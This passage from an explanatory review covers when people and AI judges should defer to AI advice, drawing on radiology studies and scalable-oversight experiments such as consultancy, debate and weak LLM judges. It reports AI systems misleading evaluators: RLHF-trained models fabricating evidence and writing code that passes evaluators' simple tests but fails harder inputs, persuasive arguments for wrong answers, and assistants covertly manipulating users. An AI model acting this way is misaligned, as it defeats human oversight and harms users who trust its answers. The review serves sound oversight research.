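This falls below one half only if *h* is above 0.9. An evaluator who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore override the assistant only when their own chance of being right exceeds 0.9.

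Over 1,000 cases, a novice who is right 60 percent of the time disagrees with the assistant 420 times, and the assistant is right in 360 of those disagreements (85.7 percent). An expert who is right 85 percent of the time disagrees 220 times, and the assistant is right in 135 of those (61.4 percent). If neither can tell which of their own answers are more reliable than usual, both should always defer, which raises their accuracy to the assistant's 90 percent.

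Both then score zero on the AI-wrong cases. The expert, who is the better evaluator, loses more, with a net loss of 0.85 compared with the novice's 0.60. *AI, Take the Wheel* treats zero as the ideal rate at which people give up correct answers for wrong advice. In this example, however, the best policy has a rate of 100 percent, because neither person has the information needed to do better.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this usual standard outcome-graded reliance. It proposes strategy-graded reliance instead, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever the AI is expected to perform better than the person. Neither the novice nor the expert has done anything wrong by that standard.

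### Knowing which answers to trust

Now suppose the expert can tell clear cases from unclear ones. Half the cases are clear, and the expert gets 98 percent of those right and 72 percent of the unclear ones, so the average is still 85 percent. The best policy is to override the assistant on clear cases and defer on unclear ones, which gives 94 percent accuracy overall.

When the AI is wrong, the expert is now right on 98 percent of the clear cases and none of the unclear ones, or 49 percent overall. The expert's net loss is 0.85 − 0.49 = 0.36, compared with 0.60 for the novice. The expert's switch rate is 42 percent and the novice's is 100 percent. Wrong advice therefore does more harm to the novice, even though both follow the best policy available to them.

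These invented numbers illustrate how rational deference could produce the clinical pattern, but real readers seldom defer as completely as this novice does.

In the example, knowing which cases are clear matters more than overall skill. A novice who gets 98 percent right on about a fifth of the cases and guesses on the rest still averages 60 percent. By overriding the advice on the clear fifth, this novice would have a net loss of 0.40, close to the expert's 0.36. The expert who can't tell clear cases from unclear ones loses 0.85.

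Even specialists find it hard to know when to trust their own judgment over an AI's. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the difficulty to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". In the aneurysm study, residents working alone were as good as neuroradiologists at dismissing the harmless spots, but they missed far more of the real aneurysms. A resident who knew they had such a record would have more reason to doubt their own dismissal when the software disagreed. It is unknown whether the residents knew this.

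Some evidence suggests that self-knowledge affects what people gain from AI. When Caplin and colleagues had people judge ages from photographs, less confident participants did relatively worse when the AI was wrong, and more confident participants did relatively worse when it was right. Even with the AI's help, 68 percent of participants did worse than if they had copied it every time.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same analysis to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with calibration one standard deviation better gained on average 0.49 percentage points more from the AI, nearly as large a difference as the average gain of 0.52. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, chance could explain the association.

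Neither study tests sensitivity, the ability that matters most in the model. Sensitivity is the part of self-knowledge that separates the expert who can identify clear cases from the one who can't. Both studies measure the other part, average calibration, on which those two experts could score equally well.

### Relaxing the assumptions

On a yes-or-no question, overriding the assistant improves accuracy on a given type of case whenever the evaluator is more accurate than the assistant on that type, whether or not their errors are independent. This follows from the earlier formula for relative expertise, *c* − *d*, where *c* is the share of cases in which an override would be right and *d* is the share in which it would be wrong.

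The net loss, however, depends heavily on which cases the assistant gets wrong. Suppose the assistant is right on 97 percent of the expert's clear cases and 83 percent of the unclear ones, so its average is still 90 percent. The expert should still override the assistant on clear cases, but these now contain only 15 percent of its errors. When the assistant is wrong, the expert's accuracy falls from 76 percent alone to 15 percent with advice, a net loss of 0.61. A novice who is right 60 percent of the time on every type of case loses 0.60, so the expert no longer has an advantage. Researchers who plant errors without regard to difficulty put more of them on clear cases than a working system would, and may therefore overestimate how much expertise protects people.

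People may also fail to notice that the assistant's evidence overlaps with their own. A doctor might count a test result twice, once when forming an opinion and again when an AI that used the same result agrees. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this error, known as correlation neglect. When the overlap is small, people still benefit from the AI. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. When it is large, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

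Averaged over all cases, an ideal Bayesian, who weighs all the evidence correctly, never loses accuracy from seeing the AI's output. But seeing it can still make them much less accurate on the cases where the AI is wrong.

#### Unequal costs and rare diseases

Evaluators should also defer differently when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from radiologists' decisions that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. A radiologist with that weighting should act as if a disease is present whenever its probability exceeds one third.

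The expert in the earlier example is right 85 percent of the time and can't tell clear cases from unclear ones. If the expert sees a disease and the assistant doesn't flag one, the probability of disease is 0.386, so the expert should override the assistant. If only the assistant flags a disease, the probability is 0.614, so the expert should accept the alarm. The novice should still defer in both situations. Rational experts would therefore catch some of the assistant's misses and accept its false alarms. In the British mammography study, experienced readers did the reverse.

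The rarity of a disease can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of aneurysm software, most flags were false alarms, while 882 of the 883 people it didn't flag had no aneurysm. In ordinary practice, a reader has good reason to doubt a flag and to be reassured by its absence. The same habit would look like a serious bias in an experiment that deliberately included many cases where the software missed the disease.

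#### An unknown or changing error rate

Evaluators rarely know exactly how accurate the assistant is. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's first ten suggestions were correct. A reader who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy, and could tell that all ten were correct, would reasonably estimate it at 11/12, or 92 percent. This estimate uses Laplace's rule, which adds one to the successes and two to the trials. But the AI was right on only 70 percent of the mammograms that followed. Readers who trusted it too much at first may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the evidence the researchers gave them.

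Experts can correct such an estimate faster. Evaluators who aren't told the right answers can only observe how often the assistant agrees with them. If their errors are independent of the assistant's, a drop in its accuracy from 90 to 70 percent lowers its agreement with the expert, who is right 85 percent of the time, from 78 to 64 percent. Its agreement with the novice, who is right 60 percent of the time, falls only from 58 to 54 percent. The novice would hardly notice this change and would keep deferring for longer, again without any error of reasoning.

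### Separating excess deference from rational deference

The ideal decision-maker that Guo and colleagues use as a yardstick can show whether people defer too much. The baseline is the accuracy of whichever is better overall, the person alone or the AI alone. The benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, then chooses the answer more likely to be right. They also calculate a constrained benchmark, for an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person but can choose which ones. Then

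reliance loss = benchmark − constrained benchmark

discrimination loss = constrained benchmark − the person's actual accuracy

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments. The table applies the same idea to the invented evaluators without this division, assuming independent errors.

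| Evaluator | Policy | Overall accuracy | Net loss on AI-wrong cases | Shortfall from the benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Always defers | 90% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Expert who can't identify clear cases | Always defers | 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Expert who can identify clear cases | Overrides on clear cases | 94% | 0.36 | 0 |
| Expert who can identify clear cases | Always defers | 90% | 0.85 | 4 |
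| Expert who can identify clear cases | Defers in 74% of disagreements, chosen at random | 89% | 0.63 | 5 |

The two experts who always defer have the same net loss, but only the one who could have identified the clear cases defers too much, and that expert's shortfall is all reliance loss. The expert in the last row defers exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, so that expert's shortfall is all discrimination loss.

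Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers. Anyone using that AI well would therefore have followed most of its wrong answers.

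The third example was an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Asking them for their own prediction before they saw the AI's reduced their reliance loss but slightly increased their discrimination loss.

When every case is unique, as with written reviews, Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes the ideal decision-maker knows which answer is right. This exaggerates how much better people could have done. The researchers report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

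*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that showing people a breakdown of an AI's advice by type of input, such as text or images, made them more willing to accept the advice but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Their acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, while their rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. A researcher who looked only at the cases where the AI was wrong would conclude that the breakdown had made people's judgment worse, but whether they were deferring too much depends on how accurate they and the AI were.

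#### How radiologists weigh an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reasoning of professionals more directly. They used data from all 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, of whom Yu and colleagues had analysed 140. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their probability estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

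To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal Bayesian. They worked with log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

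An ideal Bayesian has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence from the AI that their own reading didn't already include. A reader with automation bias has *b* greater than *d*. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. AI evidence that should move a reader from 50 to 90 percent would move the average radiologist only to about 64 percent.

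The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Unlike giving the AI too little weight, which by itself can only waste good advice, this double-counting can make a reader worse off than without the AI, because it may move their estimate too far or even in the wrong direction. In the 23 percent of assessments where the model predicted a move in the wrong direction, the AI's help increased the radiologists' average error by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

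The AI also made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and when they had been confident that a finding was absent. These losses are better evidence of faulty reasoning than losses on cases where the AI was wrong. Radiologists know the AI's prediction and their own confidence when they decide, but not whether the AI is wrong. Seeing the AI's prediction would not lower an ideal Bayesian's average accuracy within any group of cases defined by information they had. It did lower the radiologists' accuracy in such groups, so they must have used that information badly.

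These estimates of *b* and *d* come from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI, an image-reading algorithm published in 2019. They show that professionals can give an AI too little weight overall and still be harmed by it on some cases. Because the estimates describe the average radiologist, they don't show whether less experienced readers defer too much.

### Evaluators who always defer

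One objection to rational deference is that an evaluator who always defers isn't checking anything. The final answers would be the same without the novice. If the assistant's accuracy later fell to 70 percent, an expert who still always deferred would also be right only 70 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent working alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging active reasoning and verification, and a rational habit of deferring could have the same effect.

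The effort of checking makes this worse. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who wants the best personal return will accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 8 percent of the stakes, even the expert with a 98 percent chance on clear cases has no reason to override a 90 percent assistant. The expert's overall accuracy falls from 94 to 90 percent and the net loss rises from 0.36 to 0.85. This is rational for the reader but bad for the patients.

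Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy with 180 people who classified distorted images. Some could earn a bonus for solving an image correctly themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence, people followed wrong advice less often and the human-AI pairs became more accurate. When it applied to every image, some participants pursued the bonus even though this lowered accuracy.

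The objection is right that the novice's approval adds no protection. But overriding more often would only lower the novice's accuracy, and overriding in every disagreement would bring it back to 60 percent. A better response is to audit the assistant separately. An evaluator can defer on ordinary cases and still judge a random sample without seeing the advice, so that someone can compare the two sets of answers.

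An expert can do such an audit with far fewer cases than a novice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop in the assistant's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the expert with 85 percent accuracy would need to judge about 60 cases, and the novice with 60 percent accuracy about 950. Both figures assume independent errors and no answer key.

Another option is to stop asking people to approve answers they can't improve. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which chest X-rays a hospital should assign to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Given how the radiologists used the AI, the best plan rarely paired them with it. Even if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, the plan involved radiologists in only 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. If they had combined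 the evidence correctly, the best plan would have paired them with the AI much more often.

The calculation considers one finding at a time and leaves out any change in how radiologists behave once they know the AI has handled the easier cases. Most approved medical AI tools are meant to support a clinician rather than work alone, so for now many hospitals will still have a person approve the AI's output.

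## People overseeing language models that know more than they do

People who check a chatbot's answer about surgery or contract law often have no opinion of their own to compare it with. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether such people can still make good use of a model that is often wrong. Their chatbot was far weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

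The participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some answered questions from a test called MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. Others answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story. Participants could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation at any time.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
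|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Participants said it helped to ask about each option separately, to restart the conversation and see whether the answer changed, and to ask for quotations from the story.

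These results come from only four people per task. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. People overseeing a model on questions nobody can answer would not have that feedback. Using the model raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54 to 80 percent, which was somewhat higher than their accuracy, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

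### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out where the improvement came from. On the exam questions, participants sent more messages before a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than before a correct one (4.5). In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. One might expect the reverse if questioning the model exposed its mistakes.

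A simpler explanation is that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. The conversation lengths don't prove this, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers, even if questioning the model helped.

By rough arithmetic, the simple strategy could be enough to explain the participants' score. Suppose a person working alone either knows the answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57 percent, they must know about 43 percent of the answers. If they copy the model on the rest, and it is right 57 percent of the time there too, they gain another 33 points, for a total of 76 percent. This is almost exactly what the participants scored. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know.

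The same calculation for the story questions gives 72 percent, five points less than the participants scored. Participants could search the text for the model's quotations, so they could check an answer they could not have produced in the time allowed. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

If people gain mainly by answering what they know, their advantage will shrink as models improve. Let *k* be the share of questions a person knows the answer to, and *m* the model's accuracy on those questions. Then

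gain over copying the model = *k* × (1 − *m*)

With *k* at 43 percent and *m* at 57 percent, the gain is 18 points. If the model's accuracy rises to 90 percent, the gain falls to about 4 points, and at 99 percent it is less than half a point. The gain may fall even faster if models learn widely known facts first, because their remaining errors will be on questions that few people can answer. In either case, the gain falls because there are fewer questions that people can answer and the model can't, not because people have become worse at the task.

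### Evaluators who start near chance

Recchia and colleagues designed an experiment in which participants could not rely much on their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Working alone, the participants were right 55 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

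They then spent about seven minutes discussing each question with an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers had chosen each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they received the tips that had seemed to help Bowman's participants.

This set-up is a form of open consultancy, in which the assistant argues for the answer it prefers and the evaluator then judges. Many earlier experiments instead assigned the assistant an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, so an evaluator who always agreed would score 50 percent. Always agreeing in open consultancy gives the evaluator the same score as the assistant, which makes it harder to show that the evaluator's judgment has added anything. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, had in mind an assistant trained to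 argue convincingly. Recchia and colleagues left out that training, so their version was probably easier for the evaluators.

The participants' accuracy rose to 71 percent with the model's help, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying its direct answers. They answered correctly on about 82 percent of the questions that the model got right and on 72 of the 192 (38 percent) that it got wrong. If they would have guessed half of those 192 correctly on their own, the model's help lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 12 points.

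Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer despite the model's original error. In 20 of them, the model changed its position and supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer by approaching the question in several ways. Many of these successes therefore depended on the model being inconsistent. Such questioning would reveal much less if the model made the same mistake every time or deceived people competently.

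Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Reading them did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001). The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and their final probability estimates were somewhat less accurate. The model was right on most questions, so trusting it more tended to improve those estimates.

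Offering participants a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy made no detectable difference. Those who did better on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.25), and it covers all questions, not only those the model got wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment with better conditions, because seven minutes of conversation with no other source is a severe test. They hired 106 British freelancers who had done well on a shorter version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on surgery, law and Lojban, and could search the web for about 20 minutes per question but could not use other AI systems. GPT-4 had written an answer with an explanation for each question, and 75 percent of its answers were right.

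Participants estimated the probability of each option three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74 percent, so neither group did better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the points were likely to help a non-expert.

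Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer during their research even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group of 39 who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. For example, if an explanation of a legal case states nine rules correctly but misapplies a tenth, someone who looks up the nine may conclude that the whole answer is sound.

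Some of this added confidence could be reasonable. If right answers contain more true statements than wrong ones, finding a true statement is evidence for the answer. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make them more accurate than GPT-4.

Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches and averaged 73 percent, about the same as those who had seen GPT-4's answers. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points for people who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. Two scored below 60 percent, and two others scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had GPT-4's help.

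GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so the two top scorers must have been right on at least six or seven of those. Enough information was therefore available online to catch many of GPT-4's errors. If the two best scores had fallen at random among all 116 people, both would have been in the group of ten less than 1% of the time. This only hints that seeing GPT-4's answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones, because the ten were recruited separately rather than assigned at random, and the pattern was noticed only afterwards.

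Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy.

### How often people can correct the model

People without specialist training may still know things that a model doesn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, on subjects from graduate-level science to long stories. Some questions involved reading a conversation with an AI assistant and judging whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered every question. Each question was also answered by at least three people from a pool of 420 recruited online.

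The researchers set aside one source on which the model was almost perfect. On the test questions from the other sources, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so always choosing the better answer would have given an accuracy of about 78 percent.

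In practice, the best method reached 69.3 percent, 0.4 points better than the model alone and too small a gain for the study to detect reliably. The method chose between the model's answer and the people's by how confident each was. It missed most of the model's errors because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the questions about deceptive assistants, the model's confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

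Yet people could also help most on those questions. In one set of 60 conversations, some of the assistants were secretly trying to get the user to do something unsafe. The people were right 83 percent of the time and the model 82 percent, but they made different mistakes. People noticed when an assistant was manipulating the user into finding someone's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. Whether the people or the model had more expertise in these conversations depended on the kind of deception, even though the people had no special training.

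Xu and colleagues also tested whether seeing the model's suggestions helped people on the questions where the model was least confident. A new group of 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without the suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People with the suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
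| Change (points) | +17.4 | +5.3 |

Chance could explain the 5.3-point gain (*p* = 0.21), but not the 17.4-point gain. Xu and colleagues describe this contrast as evidence of over-reliance. When the model was wrong, people did adopt one of the suggestions 61 percent of the time, but their average accuracy on those questions did not fall.

Two features of the experiment help explain this. The experiment counted the model as wrong when its main answer was wrong, even if one of the two suggestions was right. People who adopted a suggestion on these questions were right 22 percent of the time and gave more than half of all the correct answers. People's accuracy on these questions could also fall by at most 19.3 points, which created a strong floor effect.

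The average also hides some questions on which the advice may have done harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong, and the majority answered correctly without them but incorrectly with them. On 18 others, the majority answered correctly despite seeing two wrong suggestions. Different people answered in each condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. People who saw no suggestions could still search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

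### Advice optimised to persuade

None of these experiments varied how persuasive the assistant was. Two evaluators who know equally little could suffer very different losses if one evaluator's assistant defends its mistakes more convincingly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied the assistant's persuasiveness directly. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the assistant could read. In the consultancy condition, the assistant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. It could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. To make the assistant more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

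Persuasion doesn't automatically lower a judge's accuracy. Let *A* be the share of right-answer arguments that the judge accepts and *W* the share of wrong-answer arguments. Then

accuracy = (*A* + 1 − *W*) ÷ 2

If more persuasive writing raises *A* and *W* equally, accuracy stays the same. It falls only if wrong arguments gain more than right ones, as they did when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Its accuracy fell as the assistants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the original models already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so the wrong arguments had more room to improve. A judge who accepted every argument would score 50 percent.

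The researchers did not repeat this comparison with people, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way. They did have people judge one highly persuasive assistant. These judges were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Most of their errors came when the assistant defended the wrong answer. When two copies of the assistant argued for opposite answers, human judges were right 88 percent of the time.

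Two differences may help explain why these people did much better than copying, while Recchia's participants did no better. Agreeing with every argument scored 50 percent in one experiment and 75 percent in the other. Khan's judges could also reason from quotations that a tool had verified, while Recchia's participants in the first experiment had only what the model told them.

Training a model on human approval can favor persuasive arguments, though developers don't normally intend this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after such training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict people's approval.

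In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, and they saw the model's answer and an argument for it. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether the output came from before or after the training.

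Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading task with a task-specific reward, evaluators approved 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it, so their accuracy on AI-wrong cases fell from about 59 to 35 percent. Across all answers, right and wrong, they misjudged the trained model 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

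Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available rather than having people provide the reward. The trained model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on harder inputs and were harder to read. On the reading task, the model learned to invent or select evidence and to keep a false argument consistent.

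The evaluators knew as much as before and the model was about as accurate, but its errors became much more convincing. A measure of relative expertise based only on accuracy would have missed this change. The experiment didn't test evaluators without the model's output, so it shows how much the harm grew but not the total net loss.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and Wen's were small even in 2024. The short time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The results show that optimising for approval can make wrong answers harder to catch, but not how strongly this affects today's models. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite more recent evidence that approval is still an unreliable sign of accuracy. In one study, people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. In another, users favourably rated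 conversations with the chatbot Claude that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

### Experts as overseers

None of these experiments compares experts with non-experts overseeing the same model. Recchia and colleagues came closest. They checked whether relevant experience predicted results in their second experiment and found that it did not, but very few participants had such experience. Of all 116 participants, including the ten who worked without AI, 16 had professional experience in medicine and ten in law, counting students of those subjects, and three had learned an invented language.

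The test would have been weak even with more experts. It measured the effect of medical experience on answers to every question, although a medical background should help mainly with those about surgery. It also combined the questions GPT-4 got right with those it got wrong, so experts could have been much better at rejecting wrong advice without the analysis showing it.

The other researchers did not compare evaluators with different levels of expertise. Xu and colleagues recruited only lay people and warn that experts might produce quite different results. Khan's judges could not read the story, so expertise would not have helped them much.

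Two participants in Bowman and colleagues' study were better than the model. Working alone, one scored 84 percent on the exam questions and the other scored 89 percent on the story questions. The researchers excluded both from the results, which was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment but removed the only two people who could have shown whether stronger evaluators lose less accuracy when the model is wrong. To find out, researchers would need to keep such people and measure everyone's accuracy, with and without the model, on the questions it gets wrong.

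Mitchell and colleagues argue that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their specialty, for example when an experienced programmer has an AI agent write code in an unfamiliar language. They cite a study in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Wen's trained model exploited a similar assumption.

They also argue that expertise may not last. People who let AI do most of a task get less practice at it, so an overseer's skill could decline while the model's improves, widening the gap between them. If developers train the next model on these overseers' approvals, it could learn the errors they missed. The paper draws on other people's research and has no new experiment, so we don't yet know how quickly people who oversee language models would lose skill.

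## Language models judging stronger language models

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because this is much faster and cheaper than paying people. When a weak model judges a stronger one, errors can pass from the assistant to the evaluator, as in the clinic. In weak-to-strong training, errors can pass from the weaker model to the stronger one. The weaker model, called the supervisor, labels examples and gets some wrong. Developers then train the stronger model, called the student, on those labels, and it may copy the mistakes.

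The two arrangements form a loop when the labels are a judge's verdicts on the student's own answers. Training then rewards the student for every mistake the judge missed.

### Judges that can't answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Six models from 2024 or earlier answered 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 on maths and reasoning. Human annotators marked each answer right or wrong, and for the finance questions these annotators were the same professionals. Five of the models then graded the answers.

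The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the annotators using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Judge | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer | Questions it couldn't answer, with a correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
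| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The judges did only slightly better than chance when grading questions they couldn't answer. They graded the same questions far better once they had a correct answer to compare with, so the main reason for their poor grading can't be that these questions were harder to grade, though they probably were.

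Kappa counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one equally, so it doesn't give separate accuracies for AI-right and AI-wrong cases. A second test comes closer to an ordinary accuracy figure. Each judge saw one right and one wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its kappa was 0.78, which means it picked correctly in at most about 89 percent of pairs. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa was 0.30, or at most about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. (Both conversions assume that the right response came first in half of the pairs.)

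Making the judge write its own answer first did not help with these pairs. On questions the judge couldn't answer, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, and none of the other four judges improved. A judge that compares responses with its own wrong answer may reject the right one. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong reference answers, judges accepted few wrong responses but rejected many right ones.

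Another experiment allows a rough estimate of how often a judge accepts wrong answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had models grade written answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, though the smaller model had got only 41 percent right when the same questions were multiple-choice. If the smaller model did no better without the options, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, or 51 percent. The same judge passed 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model that had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version, which by the same reasoning means it accepted at least about a third of that model's wrong answers. Questions are usually harder without options, so the real rates were probably higher. The judge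 was much larger than the 7B model, so a judge can accept wrong answers even when it isn't the weaker model.

### One advocate or two

These judges graded finished answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also let the assistant, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, argue its case. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, and they answered nine sets of two-option questions. In open consultancy, the assistant argued for the answer it preferred and the judge questioned it. In open debate, a second copy of the assistant argued for the other answer.

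The assistant preferred the right answer on 88 percent of questions about a text that only it could read, 84 percent of questions where the judge had the same information, and 71 percent of questions with images.

In open consultancy, the assistant convinced the judges about equally well whether it was right or wrong. They were therefore very accurate on AI-right cases and very inaccurate on AI-wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 90 percent of both right and wrong answers scores 90 percent on AI-right cases and 10 percent on AI-wrong cases. If the assistant is right 84 percent of the time, this judge is right 77 percent of the time overall, and would score 84 percent by always copying the assistant.

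In open debate, the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Rejecting right answers matters more when the assistant is usually right. If it is right 84 percent of the time, each point of accuracy lost on the questions it gets right cancels out more than five points gained on the questions it gets wrong. At 88 percent, it cancels out more than seven. Overall, judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy on the questions about a hidden text. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Debate may still be better for training, which depends on right answers earning more reward than wrong ones.

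Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer alone, but compared these results with the other methods across all questions combined. That comparison can't show the judges' net loss on questions where the AI was wrong.

In another version, Kenton and colleagues told the assistant which answer to defend. Judges rejected wrong answers more often when they were assigned than when the assistant had chosen them itself. The researchers suggest that the assistant's own errors fall on harder questions, as real errors often do in reader studies.

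Sometimes the judge missed a mistake even after a debater had pointed it out. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge decided wrongly. In 11, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

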